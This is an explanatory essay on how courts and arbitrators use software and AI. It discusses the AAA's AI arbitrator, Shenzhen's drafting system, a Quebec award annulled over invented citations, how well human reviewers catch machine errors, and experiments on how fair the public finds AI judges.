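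How likely people are to object depends a lot on what their defence is. A debtor knows whether the television arrived and whether she paid for it, so her silence is fairly good evidence on those points, as long as she got the letter. She probably doesn't know that a clause in the contract is void or that the lender should have checked her income. A payday borrower who remembers taking the money may think she has nothing to object to, so her silence is some evidence that she borrowed it but very little evidence of how much the lender can lawfully claim back.

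The EU's Court of Justice has struggled with this for years. A court is supposed to disregard unfair terms in consumer contracts even if the consumer doesn't complain, and Kalamees and colleagues trace the rulings on this duty. In a Spanish case from 2012, the Court of Justice held that national law must let a judge who already has the necessary facts strike out an unfair term even if the consumer has stayed silent. Otherwise a business could escape the rules by applying for a payment order instead of suing. The court went further in 2016, in a case about an unpaid €30,000 loan. A Spanish court official had issued a payment order after nobody answered, and no judge could examine the contract either then or when the lender sought to enforce the order. The Court of Justice held that a judge must be able to examine it at one of those stages.

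Two years later the court considered Poland's rules for objecting. Consumers had two weeks to object, had to set out their reasons, facts and evidence, and had to pay three-quarters of the court fee. The court thought these rules would discourage consumers from objecting, so their failure to object couldn't justify leaving the contract unchecked. Germany's procedure is stronger by that test because people can object free of charge and without giving reasons. In another case the court held that a heavy workload doesn't excuse a failure to check the contract, which is a problem for a procedure meant to save courts work.

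Estonian courts have a more basic difficulty, because they usually have no contract to check. They could at least measure the problem by taking a random sample each year of a few hundred cases in which the debtor did not respond, requiring the contract and the credit check, and having a judge decide them properly. Neither the Estonian nor the German statistics include an error rate for the orders that nobody challenged.

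A language model could also read the documents in every case, and might well catch unlawful interest, missing credit checks and debts that a lender has claimed twice. But it would then be deciding the merits from one side's documents, and two of the models in Suttle and Lillis's experiment changed their decision most of the time after reading a single argument for the other side. A court using a model this way would do better to let it block an order or refer the case to a judge than to let it find that a debtor who hasn't responded owes the money.

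## Arbitrators and courts that let AI draft and a human sign

In Estonia and Germany, software can issue payment orders quickly because nobody weighs the merits of the claim. The American Arbitration Association (AAA) is trying to speed up decisions on the merits. In November 2025 it launched an "AI arbitrator", which reads both sides' documents and drafts a decision that takes effect only when a human arbitrator signs it. Since 2024, courts in Shenzhen, in southern China, have used a system that drafts the reasons for judges' decisions. Officially, a human decides every case under both systems, but whether that is true in practice depends on how carefully the human checks the draft before signing.

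### The AI arbitrator, step by step

In arbitration, the parties agree to let a private arbitrator decide their dispute instead of a court, and courts will normally enforce the award without asking whether it was right. The American Arbitration Association (AAA) is a century-old nonprofit that handles over half a million cases a year, according to The Verge's *The surprising case for AI judges*. Its AI arbitrator takes only two-party construction disputes that need no live hearing. The law firm Mayer Brown (2025) reports that the AAA trained it on more than 1,500 construction awards. Experts then labelled examples to refine it, according to the AAA's *AAA-ICDR AI Arbitrator Now Available for Documents-Only Construction Cases* (2025). The system has therefore learned largely from past arbitrators' decisions, and may have learned their shared mistakes.

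Suppose a roofer says a builder owes her $40,000 for extra work. The builder replies that the contract required written approval for extras, which she never got. The American Arbitration Association's *AI Led Arbitration Rules* (2026) set the deadlines, and the association's web page for the service, *AI Arbitrator*, explains what the system does at each stage.

1. The roofer files her claim online and pays $2,500. The builder has ten business days to agree to the process. If it refuses, she gets her money back, and the case goes to ordinary arbitration if the contract provides for that.
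2. The roofer sends her statement and evidence, the builder answers, and she can reply. Each turn lasts up to ten business days.
3. The AI summarises each side's claims, evidence and legal sources. Both sides check the summaries and comment on them.
4. The AI picks a human arbitrator from the association's list. Either side can object to that person.
5. The AI summarises the key issues, and the arbitrator edits them. The AI then analyses each issue, and the arbitrator can give it feedback.
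6. The AI drafts an award with brief reasons. The arbitrator can approve, edit or rewrite any part of it before signing.

After that, the arbitrator can correct only clerical, typing and arithmetic errors.

Requiring consent protects the builder much better than the Estonian procedure protects a debtor. A builder who ignores the claim hasn't agreed to the AI process, so it can't lose there by staying silent. But the parties can also agree in advance, and a small subcontractor may have little choice about the contract's terms.

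The American Arbitration Association describes the arbitrator's role differently on its web page and in its rules. On the web page, it promises "100% Human Judgment" and describes the AI as mainly a tool for analysing and summarising. Under the rules, both parties consent to the AI making "a preliminary decision", which the arbitrator reviews, revises as needed and finalises. The words "revising as needed" were missing from that clause in the association's *AI Led Arbitration Rules* (2025), so it presumably added them to make clear that arbitrators should change drafts they disagree with. The rules seem more accurate than the web page, because an arbitrator who signs the draft unchanged has adopted a decision that the AI reached first.

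The best part of the design may be letting the parties check the summaries. Bridget McCormack, who ran the association when it launched the service, told The Verge that she had undervalued this at first. Few judges tell the parties how they understand the case before deciding it. In Posner and Saran's war crimes experiment, GPT-4o's summaries may have left out the details that made one defendant likeable. A party to an AAA case could put such details back. But the parties never see the AI's analysis of the key issues or its draft award. If the AI misses a rule that a builder can waive written approval by its conduct, only the arbitrator can catch the mistake.

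The association also sells a "Resolution Simulator", which uses the same technology to predict, from one side's papers, how an arbitrator might see a case. It could help the roofer decide whether her claim is worth bringing. But a builder with many disputes could presumably use it to learn which wording the system responds to. Purushothama and colleagues' insurance experiment suggests that small changes in wording can matter.

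### Savings figures and a nearly empty docket

The association says the AI arbitrator cuts costs by 35–45% and time by 20–25%, and calls these "early results" on its web page. Quinn Emanuel's *The AI Arbitrator* (2026) reports that the AI arbitrator had not produced an award as of March 2026, partly because both parties have to agree to use it. When The Verge interviewed McCormack, there was one case on the docket. The savings figures therefore probably come from tests, projections or at most a handful of real cases.

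They also don't fit well with another of the association's figures. Bloomberg Government's *Robot Arbitrators Spark Conflicts Over AI in Dispute Resolution* (2026) reports that the association told Bloomberg cases would take 30–45 days, compared with 60–75 now. Comparing the low ends of those ranges, and then the high ends, gives a saving of 40–50%, about twice the saving promised on the web page. The law firm Akin's *International Arbitration* describes the 30–45 days as a projection.

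Even 45 days looks optimistic under the rules. If the roofer and the builder use all their time, the builder's first response and the three rounds of papers take 40 business days, and the award can take another five after the deadline for commenting on the summaries. That adds up to nine weeks, or 63 calendar days, not counting the time for comments or any counterclaim. The AI can shorten the end of the case, but most of the time is for the parties to prepare their papers, and they may need it to find their documents.

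The cost figure is easier to believe, since the association sets the price. If the 35–45% saving refers to the $2,500 fee, the ordinary procedure would cost roughly $3,800 to $4,500. The fee has to cover the association's administration and the arbitrator's pay, so it can't buy many hours of an experienced construction lawyer's time. A court would want to know how many hours the arbitrator spends on each case, but the association's figures don't include this.

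In March 2026 the American Arbitration Association still offered the service only for construction cases and expected to expand it later in the year, according to its *AAA Wins Legalweek Leaders in Tech Law Award for the AI Arbitrator*. It doesn't seem to have published a count of awards since then. Law360's *American Arbitration Association CEO Departs After 3 Years* reported that the association's chief executive was due to step down on 2 October. The slow start is weak evidence about the quality of the drafts, but it suggests that a service that needs both sides' consent will get few cases at first. The side that expects to lose, or that owes the money, often has no reason to want a faster decision.

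### Shenzhen's judges decide before the AI writes

Shenzhen's courts have far more cases and use AI in a different order. Their system went live on 28 June 2024 and has since helped with more than 600,000 cases, according to *AI参与深圳超60万件案件审理，司法公正如何保障？* (2026), an interview in the business news outlet 第一财经 with Liu Zhuang, a law professor at the University of Hong Kong. Liu talked to about twenty of the judges and developers in 2024. Eleven judges worked full-time with a technology company to build the system. It first handled civil and commercial cases and now also covers criminal and administrative ones.

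The system has three main functions. It summarises the facts from the claim, the defence and the evidence, and identifies what the parties disagree about. It suggests questions for the judge to ask at the hearing, which the courts consider most useful for inexperienced judges. Once the judge has reached a preliminary decision, it drafts the reasons, which the judge then revises. Chinese judges are responsible for life for the quality of their cases, and Liu expects this division of work to last at least another ten years.

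It isn't clear how much of this happened in each of the 600,000 cases. The total may include cases where the system only summarised a file as well as cases where it wrote most of the reasons. 第一财经 gives no figures on how much time the system saves, how many parties appeal or how often a higher court changes the result. The courts could have these figures internally, and it would be useful to publish them soon, because China's Supreme People's Court has already added the system's functions to its national platform, which 23 courts are testing before a general rollout.

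Some judges who handle small loan cases have little interest in the system because those cases need hardly any complicated reasoning. AI drafting may therefore save judges the least time on the simple, repetitive cases that seem easiest to decide without a judge, which would make it less useful for clearing a backlog. Some judges also find the system of limited use in the most complex cases, though others who hear company disputes disagree. One experienced judge liked that it doesn't lose details from a long file.

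Liu thinks the risk of invented legal sources is very low. The system looks up laws in an official database, and Chinese judgments don't cite earlier cases in their reasons, so there are no precedents for it to invent. He is more worried about what he calls an echo of bias. The system always supplies a well-organised argument for whatever the judge first decided, so a judge with a mistaken first impression gets help defending it. This could get worse as the system's writing improves. Liu says he doesn't have enough evidence to show that it happens.

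The two sequences carry different risks. An AAA arbitrator may accept the AI's view because it comes first, while a Shenzhen judge may keep a bad initial view because the AI makes it look good. Shenzhen's sequence at least makes it harder for the judge to have no view at all.

Abu Dhabi's planned platform would help judges draft documents and give them recommendations, though judges would still decide, according to the law firm HSF Kramer. Khaleej Times' *Abu Dhabi to launch world’s first AI judicial platform in September 2026* (2026) reported that the first phase was due to begin that month and the rest to follow over 18 months. Frankfurt's local court has worked with IBM on a much narrower tool for air passengers' compensation claims. It extracts details such as the flight number and the length of the delay, and offers the judge passages from earlier judgments to reuse. These claims suit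 such a tool because EU law sets the compensation by distance, so the judgments differ in only a few facts.

### The award that a Quebec court set aside

In April 2026, Justice Martin Sheehan of the Quebec Superior Court annulled an arbitration award in *Association des ressources intermédiaires d'hébergement du Québec (ARIHQ) c. Santé Québec* (2026) because he concluded that the arbitrator had left the decision to AI. This seems to be the first time a state court has overturned an AI-drafted award, according to Wolters Kluwer's *ARIHQ v Santé Québec*.

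Osman, a company that houses adults who need care, sought about C$1.2 million from a public health authority for the period before its first resident arrived, saying that it had places available but was not paid for them. The authority gave its final refusal in November 2021. Osman's trade association sent a formal notice of the dispute in August 2024, although the contract allowed only 90 days. The arbitrator, Michel Jeanniot, heard the parties for half a day in July 2025 and dismissed the claim a month later as too late.

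Osman and the association first argued that Quebec law doesn't let a contract shorten the three-year time limit for bringing a claim. Sheehan rejected this. A Quebec court can't annul an award just because the arbitrator got the law wrong, and the province's Court of Appeal had already upheld a similar notice clause in a building contract.

Their second argument was that the arbitrator hadn't followed the agreed procedure, because AI had done his work. To support his own reasoning, Jeanniot had cited one article that nobody could find and four decisions that didn't exist. The other cases in the award appeared only where he summarised the parties' arguments. Sheehan had no admission or expert evidence that Jeanniot had used AI, but a civil court only has to find that something is more likely than not. He concluded that Jeanniot had delegated his authority and given up his role of checking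 the result.

The health authority pointed to rulings that had upheld immigration decisions made with a software tool called Chinook. Sheehan distinguished them because the evidence in those cases showed that an officer had made the decision, while Chinook only displayed the files more conveniently.

Sheehan's argument that arbitrators should write their own reasons applies well beyond this case. Osman and the authority had agreed to choose from a list of ten people, and they were entitled to a decision by the one they chose. Writing the reasons also tests the decision, and he quoted the Court of Appeal's observation that people often discover their first impression was wrong when they try to give reasons for it. Shenzhen's judges give up some of that test when they let AI write the first draft, which is very close to Liu's concern. Sheehan accepted that arbitrators may use researchers, clerks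 and translation help, as long as they remain responsible for the writing.

The award may have been correct in law. Sheehan thought its result was compatible with the Court of Appeal's ruling on notice clauses, although another arbitrator had decided the same question differently. The parties still had to choose a new arbitrator and start again. A study that measured accuracy only by outcomes might have counted Jeanniot's award as right, but Osman had good reason to reject it, because nobody Osman had chosen seemed to have checked whether the supporting cases were real.

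Under Sheehan's ruling, an award could still stand if the arbitrator had used AI only slightly, or if the false citations concerned a minor point. He also left open whether a court hearing an ordinary appeal could uphold a correct decision despite such a failure.

The ruling would apply less easily to the AAA's service, whose users agree to let the AI make a preliminary decision. The AI also picks the arbitrator. Arbitration Matters' *Québec* suggests that parties who agreed to AI decision-making would have very little room to challenge the result, which seems right if they agreed to a decision by AI alone. But AAA users also agree to human review of the draft, so an arbitrator who signed without reading it would be breaking the agreement too.

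The roofer would have trouble proving it. She never sees the AI's draft, so she can't tell what the arbitrator changed, and under the rules she can't call the arbitrator as a witness in a later lawsuit. US courts also have only narrow powers to overturn awards. David Horton, a law professor at the University of California, Davis, told Bloomberg Government that he doubts a single invented citation would be enough to overturn one. In an earlier US case, a challenger accused an AAA arbitrator of using ChatGPT to decide a dispute with the games company Valve. A federal court dismissed the challenge in December 2025 for lack of jurisdiction, without ruling on the use of AI.

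### When a signature stops being a decision

Simson (2026), in *AI Use In Arbitration Faces Red-Line Questions*, asks how anyone could detect too much reliance on AI without obvious signs such as invented cases. Osman could challenge the award only because the citations were false. A system that looks up real sources, as Shenzhen's does, removes that clue but doesn't make the human read more carefully. Courts will probably see fewer fake citations as models improve, but this won't be evidence that judges are checking more.

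An unchanged draft doesn't prove that nobody checked it either, because a good draft may need no changes. A more useful test is whether the person who signed knew enough about the case to disagree and was free to do so. Suppose the AI's draft in the consultant's £7,000 claim finds that the manager never emailed her complaint. Even if the draft reads well, the judge has to open the file, look at the manager's sent folder, and perhaps question her to know whether that finding is right. A judge who reads only the draft can correct its grammar and spot a strange legal argument, but can't decide what happened.

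By this test, the fraud finding against Kristen Mendyk in Michigan, which took several seconds, was not a human decision. An AAA arbitrator who edits the list of issues and checks the disputed evidence clearly does make a human decision. An arbitrator who reads the AI's summaries and the parties' comments, but none of the original documents, is somewhere in between. The parties' comments help because each side will usually complain if the summary leaves out its best evidence.

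In August 2026, a US court took a much simpler view, though on the different question of judicial immunity. In *Phillips v. Parlade*, a litigant sued a Nevada state judge, alleging that she had relied wholly on AI to rule in the case. The litigant argued that judicial immunity shouldn't cover a ruling made "without any discretionary human thought" because it couldn't be a judicial act. Judge Gloria Navarro dismissed the suit based on the kind of act involved, since issuing a ruling is a normal part of a judge's job. How the state judge had reached her ruling made no difference, as Reason's account of the dismissal explains. Nobody has established whether the allegation was true.

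This is a reasonable approach to immunity, which protects even malicious rulings. The litigant could still appeal or ask for disciplinary proceedings. But appeals courts mainly check whether an order was right, and they might uphold a correct order even if no human had thought about it. Together with Sheehan's remark about appeals, the Nevada ruling suggests that a judge who signs accurate AI drafts without reading them may face only discipline, and only if someone finds out.

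### How often reviewers catch the machine's mistakes

Research on people who review a computer's output gives mixed results. From 2014, Polish job centres used software to sort unemployed people into three groups, which determined the help they could get. Clerks could change the result, but Niklas, Sztandar-Sztanderska and Szymielewicz (2015), in *Profiling the Unemployed in Poland*, reported that they did so in fewer than one case in a hundred. The software may have been right about most people's job prospects, but it was probably not right about 99 in every 100.

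Staff at a child welfare hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, did better. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) found that when a fault made the software display some wrong risk scores, staff were less likely to follow those scores than the right ones. They had other information about the families, so they didn't depend on the score alone. Neither study involved a judge or a language model, and a score is easier to doubt than several pages of persuasive reasons. Still, the hotline study suggests that reviewers need their own source of information about the case.

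Courts that measure review by counting how many drafts judges change can be badly misled. In an invented example, two judges each review 1,000 AI drafts, of which 100 are wrong.

| | Careful judge | Hasty judge |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong drafts corrected | 50 | 30 |
| Right drafts made wrong | 18 | 45 |
| Drafts changed in total | 68 | 75 |
| Wrong decisions signed | 68 | 115 |

The hasty judge changes more drafts but leaves the parties worse off than if nobody had reviewed the drafts. In a court's annual report, the number of changes would make the review look effective.

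A better method would be to plant mistakes in the drafts. Airports test baggage screeners by adding images of weapons to some X-rays. A court could remove a key document from the summary in a few drafts, or give an email the wrong date, and count how many judges notice before anything takes effect. It would have to correct the drafts afterwards and tell judges in advance about the practice. Neither the AAA nor Shenzhen's courts seem to have published results from such a test.

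Planted mistakes would matter even more if the drafts were very good. If one draft in 200 is wrong and a judge signs ten a day, the judge will see about one wrong draft a month. Few people would keep checking the evidence closely after weeks of correct drafts, and the court would have little idea when they had stopped.

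## Experiments on whether people accept an AI judge as fair

When a judge signs an AI draft, the parties usually can't tell how carefully the judge read it, but they may accept the decision simply because a judge was involved. Researchers have studied this by describing a case to members of the public, varying who decides it, and asking how fair the procedure was. The fairness gap is the difference between how people rate a decision made by a human and how they rate the same decision made by an AI system.

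### John Smith loses three cases

Chen, Stremitzer and Tobia (2022), in *Having Your Day in Robot Court*, ran two large experiments of this kind. In September 2020 they gave 1,710 US adults a short story about a 25-year-old called John Smith, who had one of three problems:

- He bought a $2,500 camera that he thought had a smudge on the lens, and wanted his money back through arbitration.
- Police found four pounds of marijuana in his car, and he asked for bail before his trial.
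- He waved a gun during a bank robbery, the teller died of a heart attack, and he faced between five and fifteen years for manslaughter.

John lost in every story and, depending on the case, was denied a refund, denied bail or given the maximum sentence. The stories also varied in whether a human or an algorithm decided, whether John had a hearing, and whether anyone could understand how the decision was made. With three kinds of case, this made 24 versions. Each participant read one and rated, from 1 to 7, how far they agreed that the procedure was fair.

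The algorithm scored 0.47 points lower than the human. In a second experiment, with 5,086 people and only the bail story, the gap was 0.58. With gaps of this size, a randomly chosen person who had read about the human judge would give a higher rating than one who had read about the algorithm only about six times in ten. The algorithm's average in the second experiment was about 4.2, just above the midpoint, so people on average narrowly agreed that its procedure was fair even though John stayed in jail.

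The kind of case affected fairness ratings more than whether a human or an algorithm decided it. People rated the human arbitrator in the camera case about 3.6, but gave 4.4 to an algorithm that sentenced a defendant to fifteen years in prison. Chen and colleagues suggest that people may see private arbitration as less fair than a public court. The gap between human and algorithm ratings was 0.35 for the camera case, 0.41 for bail and 0.56 for sentencing, but the differences between these gaps could easily be due to chance.

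### What a hearing and a clear decision added

In the algorithm's version of a hearing, John spoke to a computer that transcribed his words, so that the algorithm could assess his credibility and emotions. Understandable decisions followed a flowchart, and anyone could see how much each factor mattered and what would have changed the result. A hearing and an understandable decision each raised the ratings by about 0.3 points in both experiments.

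People rated an algorithm that offered both about as fair as a human judge who offered neither. Chen and colleagues call this "algorithmic offsetting". It is a lopsided comparison, though, because a human judge can offer a hearing too. The regression results from the second experiment imply these averages:

| Bail decision | Human judge | Algorithm | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| No hearing | 4.59 | 4.08 | 0.52 |
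| Hearing | 4.95 | 4.30 | 0.65 |
| Hard to understand | 4.60 | 4.06 | 0.54 |
| Easy to understand | 4.94 | 4.32 | 0.62 |

The gap between the human and the algorithm didn't shrink when both offered a hearing, and it may have grown slightly. A hearing added less for the algorithm than for the human in both experiments, though neither experiment alone shows a statistically significant difference. Combining the two puts the difference at about 0.17 points, which is borderline significant. People seem to see some value in a hearing before a machine, but they may well value it less than one before a human.

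Whether an AI system can make up for being seen as less fair therefore depends on what the court offers now. In the consultant's £7,000 claim, a district judge already hears both sides and gives reasons, so an AI system couldn't close the gap by doing the same. It has more room to improve on procedures where nobody gets a hearing, such as payment orders.

A language model also can't easily provide the flowchart. It can write clear reasons, but a reader can't use them to work out how changing one fact would change the result. A court could rerun the case with that fact changed, which would be closer than written reasons to what participants read about.

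### Why people preferred the human

Chen and colleagues also asked whether the decision-maker had considered all the relevant facts, whether it had understood John's perspective, how often its decisions were correct, and whether John felt he had a good chance to make his arguments. They then ran a mediation analysis, which estimates how much of an effect each belief explains. If beliefs about accuracy explained the whole gap in perceived fairness, people who thought the two judges equally accurate would also rate them equally fair.

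| Belief | Share of the fairness gap it explains |
|---|---|
| Accuracy | 29% |
| Thoroughness | 27% |
| Understanding John's perspective | 12% |
| John's chance to speak | 2% |

The 2% means that people hardly ever rated the algorithm lower because of a worse chance to speak. They still cared about being heard, since a hearing raised the ratings of both the human and the algorithm.

Chen and colleagues find this encouraging for AI judges. A machine may never understand a defendant as a person does, but a court can measure its accuracy, and the gap might close as the evidence improves. That may be too hopeful, because the stories already described both the human and the algorithm as highly accurate, and people still thought the algorithm made more mistakes. They might not believe a court that published good test results either.

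The analysis is also weak evidence of causation. The researchers assigned the type of judge at random, but they couldn't assign people's beliefs about it, and they asked about fairness before accuracy. Someone who dislikes the idea of a robot judge might call it unfair and then give it a low accuracy score for the same reason. Chen and colleagues adjusted for people's trust in legal authorities, but they accept that nobody can verify the analysis's main assumption.

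### A judge who takes a brief look

In *Mitigating the judicial human–AI fairness gap*, Chen, Hermstrüwer and colleagues (2026) tested what happens when a human reviews the algorithm's recommendation and has the final say. Their two experiments, with 7,651 participants, again used sentencing, bail and arbitration. Some of the human judges reviewed the case thoroughly and others only briefly, according to the University of Hong Kong's announcement of a talk on the research (*Mitigating the Judicial Human-AI Fairness Gap*, 2026).

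Adding a human reviewer removed the fairness gap, even when the review was minimal. Demir, Rose and colleagues (2026) found much the same in *AI, Human, and Hybrid Judges*, but their study had only 264 participants and could easily have missed a modest difference.

British evidence points the other way. Sargeant describes two experiments by Joe Tomlinson and colleagues (2025) about a tribunal that hears benefit appeals. A judge made every decision, and AI only produced summaries. When the judge worked without AI, 58% of participants agreed that the process ensured fairness, compared with 22% when AI summarised the case documents. Many saw the summaries as a shortcut that a judge shouldn't take. In Kenya, however, a survey of 2,246 people found no significant difference in perceived legitimacy between decisions informed by an AI law clerk and those informed by a human one.

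The Kenyan judge had help in both versions, while in Britain the AI replaced some of the judge's own reading. Perhaps people object more to judges who don't do the work themselves than to AI, but that wouldn't explain why participants in the 2026 experiments didn't mind a brief review. Nobody seems to have a good explanation for the conflict yet.

Adding a human reviewer closed the fairness gap between a robot court and a human court completely among White and conservative participants, but only partly among Black liberals. In the first of the two experiments, the gap was smaller among Black participants than among White ones, according to Tinbergen Institute's *Mitigating the Judicial Human-AI Fairness Gap* (2025). Some Black participants may have less confidence in human judges to begin with, so removing a human judge or adding a human reviewer changes their view less. This is a guess,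 and it doesn't fit easily with a survey of 1,800 Americans that Sargeant describes, in which Black participants rated judges' legitimacy somewhat higher overall than White and Hispanic participants did. Whatever the reason, a court that looked only at average ratings could miss a loss of confidence in one group.

Chen and colleagues warn of "human-washing", in which token oversight makes a bad algorithm look acceptable. It is reasonable to value a judge with the final say, who can stop an absurd result and answer for the decision, so the participants weren't necessarily naive. But their ratings didn't reflect how few errors a judge can catch in a brief review.

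Human review can even make decisions less accurate. *Man and machine* (2026), a review of research on AI and judging, cites a laboratory study in which people who saw an algorithm's recommendations predicted better than people who didn't, but still did significantly worse than the algorithm alone. The paper also cites an analysis of 22 observational studies in which people outside the laboratory often overrode AI recommendations, though this doesn't show that their changes improved the decisions. The finding on brief review therefore suggests that a court could win public approval without giving the parties any real protection.

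A court that followed the fairness ratings could also choose the wrong system. It would have a judge glance at every AI draft rather than let AI decide alone, even if anyone who objected to an AI decision could have a full hearing before a human. But a party with a good case might be better off with the full hearing.

The 2026 experiments didn't compare these two systems, but people might value a right to object. *A Methodological Framework and Questionnaire for Investigating Perceived Algorithmic Fairness* (2025) describes an earlier study in which the chance to contest a decision raised perceived fairness, while human oversight had no detectable effect.

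### Good reasons and empty ones

Participants in the John Smith experiments read that a decision was easy to understand, but they never saw any reasons for it. Henning and Langenbach (2024), in *Bridging the Human-Automation Fairness Gap*, showed people the reasons themselves. They gave 4,250 Germans three imagined decisions by public authorities, about moving a refugee to another city, a daycare place and admission to a master's course. The letter either carried an official's signature or stated that the decision was fully automated. These were administrative decisions, not court judgments, but the daycare letter shows how the reasons varied:

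- No reasons. The mother learns only that there is no place for her daughter.
- Empty reasons. The letter adds that the authority followed the applicable regulations.
- The general rule. Places depend on the capacity of the daycare centres that parents choose.
- What would have changed the result. She might have got a place if she had considered centres further away.
- The cause. The centres she chose have no places left.

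The last two also included the general rule. The table shows the difference between each version's rating and the rating of a human decision without reasons, after adjusting for things like age and education.

| Reasons | Human | Automated | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | −0.58 | 0.58 |
| Empty | +0.40 | −0.28 | 0.68 |
| General rule | +0.34 | −0.10 | 0.44 |
| What would have changed the result | +0.74 | +0.53 | 0.21 |
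| The cause | +0.82 | +0.64 | 0.19 |

Giving reasons specific to the person's case raised ratings of automated decisions more than ratings of human ones, which removed most of the gap between them. People also rated an automated decision with such reasons well above a human decision without any. The gap almost vanished for university admission, but about 0.3 points remained for daycare.

This favors using language models, which can write individual reasons for every case at almost no cost, as many overworked human officials can't. But empty reasons also raised the ratings, by 0.4 points for human decisions and 0.3 for automated ones. When a human decided university admissions, people rated the empty reasons about as highly as the individual ones.

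The individual reasons in the experiment were also true, because the researchers had made up the case. If a language model's letter falsely told the mother that her chosen centres were full, she would probably find it just as fair until she checked with one of them.

### Which cases people would give to AI

The three John Smith stories produced similar gaps, so the type of case may hardly matter when a person faces a company or the state, as John did in all three. None of the stories involved a dispute between family members or neighbours.

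Fujita and Watamura (2026), in *Psychological Features of Dispute Content and Public Acceptance of AI*, asked 1,384 people in Japan how acceptable an AI decision would be in 46 disputes. They then sorted the disputes into two groups that tended to get similar answers. In disputes about personal relationships, people strongly preferred a human. In disputes about institutions and procedures, they were more willing to accept AI, though they still preferred a human in most of them. A divorce presumably belongs in the first group and a disagreement about a parking permit in the second.

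A second study with 596 people found the same two groups. When the researchers varied how emotional a dispute was and how typical it was of its kind, people's answers changed, but not all in the same way. People's expectations of AI were the best predictor of their answers, accounting for about a quarter of the variation.

In two experiments with 1,822 people in total, participants agreed that an algorithmic judge would be cheaper and faster but trusted a human judge more. Their trust in the algorithm was especially low in emotionally complicated cases, but not in technically complicated ones.

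These preferences fit reasonably well with the cases that look easiest to hand over to AI, such as unpaid invoices, but not perfectly, because a dispute can be both institutional and emotional. The fraud accusations in Michigan were institutional, and they were very likely emotional for the people accused.

### What people choose when money is at stake

Rating a court's fairness has no consequences for the participant, so the rating may not predict what they would do. The same 1,822 participants also said they would be more likely to go to court if a human judge decided the case. If claimants did stay away from an AI court, its shorter queue would make it look more efficient, even though some people would have given up on valid claims. Defendants can't stay away, but they can appeal, so their disapproval might raise the appeal rate.

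In a laboratory game, researchers observed people's choices rather than their stated intentions, with real money at stake, though only a few euros. In each round, four players received 200 points each and decided how much to put into a shared project, while a fifth player watched. Anyone who put in less than the full amount had to pay a penalty, and could choose whether a computer or the fifth player would impose it. In one version, the penalty for keeping half of the 200 was either 95 or 150 points. The computer picked one at random, while the fifth player could choose.

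Players who had broken the rule badly preferred the computer when they didn't know how severe the penalty would be, perhaps because they expected a human to be angry with them. Afterwards, people rated the computer's and the human's penalties as similarly fair, except that they rated the milder penalty as fairer when a human chose it. They seem to give a person credit for choosing not to be harsher, but not a computer that picks the penalty at random.

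*Ruled by robots* (2024) found an even clearer split between choices and ratings. In an online experiment about redistributing money, over 60% of participants chose to have an algorithm decide rather than a human, yet people rated the humans' decisions more favourably. Fear of human bias did not explain why they chose the algorithm. Their ratings depended mostly on what they stood to gain and on their own ideas of fairness.

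Sargeant describes experiments in which people in the UK were more willing to act on legal advice from a language model than from a lawyer when they didn't know which was which. The difference disappeared when they knew the source. A low rating for an AI judge may therefore reflect people's knowledge that an AI made the decision more than anything in the decision itself.

These results suggest that people who rate AI judges as less fair might not always avoid them. But the results don't show that people would be happy with an AI court. A few euros in a game are very different from losing £7,000, and both algorithms had a much simpler job than judging.

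### No evidence from people with real cases

Participants in almost all of these experiments read about someone else's imagined case, so they faced no jail or debt themselves. In the John Smith experiments, around a fifth of them couldn't recall whether John had a hearing, which people rarely forget about their own case. Someone who has really lost a case might care much less about who decided it and much more about the result, or might blame the machine for the loss.

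The participants' views may also be out of date. Chen, Stremitzer and Tobia collected responses in 2020 and 2021, before ChatGPT existed, and described an algorithm that used "advanced statistical and machine learning techniques". Few participants would have pictured a system that could discuss the case with them. The 2026 experiments still found a fairness gap, so familiarity with such systems hasn't removed it.

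Using legal AI can quickly change people's opinion of it. In a small US study that Sargeant cites, people's trust in an AI legal help tool rose from 2.7 to 4.2 out of 6 after they had used it, even though the tool had invented court cases. Members of the German public also became more willing to accept AI in sentencing after researchers told them about unequal sentencing by human judges. Bavarian judges, who already knew about the problem, were much more sceptical and didn't change their views.

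Courts could learn far more from people whose own cases were handled with AI, but Sargeant's July 2026 Nuffield review found no UK study of them. It counted 45 AI tools in use or in development in UK justice, only a small minority of which had a published evaluation.

A court that tested AI-only decisions could fill this gap fairly cheaply by assigning suitable small claims at random to an AI system or a judge, with the same right to a fresh hearing in both groups. It could then ask the losing parties how fair they thought the procedure was and record how many of them paid on time.

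## Laws that forbid or allow a decision without a judge

A court would first need a law that allowed such a trial. Few laws mention AI judges, so most of the relevant rules concern other subjects, such as guilty pleas, personal data or the right to a fair trial. One of the clearest examples is an English law that allows a criminal conviction without a judge, though it doesn't involve AI.

### Automatic online conviction in England and Wales

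The *Judicial Review and Courts Act 2022* created a procedure in which a defendant pleads guilty online and receives a conviction and a standard penalty without any magistrate looking at the case. It has four main conditions:

- The offence is one that only magistrates' courts try and that can't lead to prison. Ministers have to name it in regulations, and both Houses of Parliament have to approve them.
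- The defendant is an adult or an organisation.
- The prosecutor has served the written charge and the other required documents, and has chosen to offer the online option.
- The defendant pleads guilty, agrees to the conviction and agrees to the penalty.

The government proposed to start with three offences: travelling on a train without a valid ticket, travelling on a tram without one, and fishing with a rod without a licence. The Ministry of Justice's *Explanatory Memorandum to the Magistrates’ Courts Act 1980* (2024) describes them as simple and common, with enough past sentences to set a standard fine. According to Legal Futures' *Computer says ‘guilty’*, they are strict liability offences, so the prosecutor doesn't have to prove dishonesty or intent. In that respect, they are much better suited to software than Michigan's fraud cases were.

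Suppose an inspector catches a passenger without a ticket. The train company charges her, and she goes online and sees everything she would have to pay. The regulations fix the fine and the surcharge, but the prosecutor sets the costs and the compensation, up to a maximum. Some human discretion therefore remains, but it belongs to the prosecution. Accepting the penalty convicts her, and nobody weighs any evidence. She then has a short period to change her mind, and 28 days to pay.

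If she ignores the offer, she doesn't lose by default. A magistrate can still decide her case on the papers, under the single justice procedure, or she can ask for a hearing. This is better than Estonia's payment orders and Michigan's fraud findings, where people could lose just by not responding.

A guilty plea can be mistaken, because people can admit the facts without knowing the law. Under the railway byelaws, a passenger who boards without a ticket commits no offence if no ticket machine or office was working at the station where she started. A passenger who doesn't know this may think she is guilty. A magistrate reading her explanation might notice the defence, but nobody would notice it in the online procedure, which is meant for people who offer no explanation.

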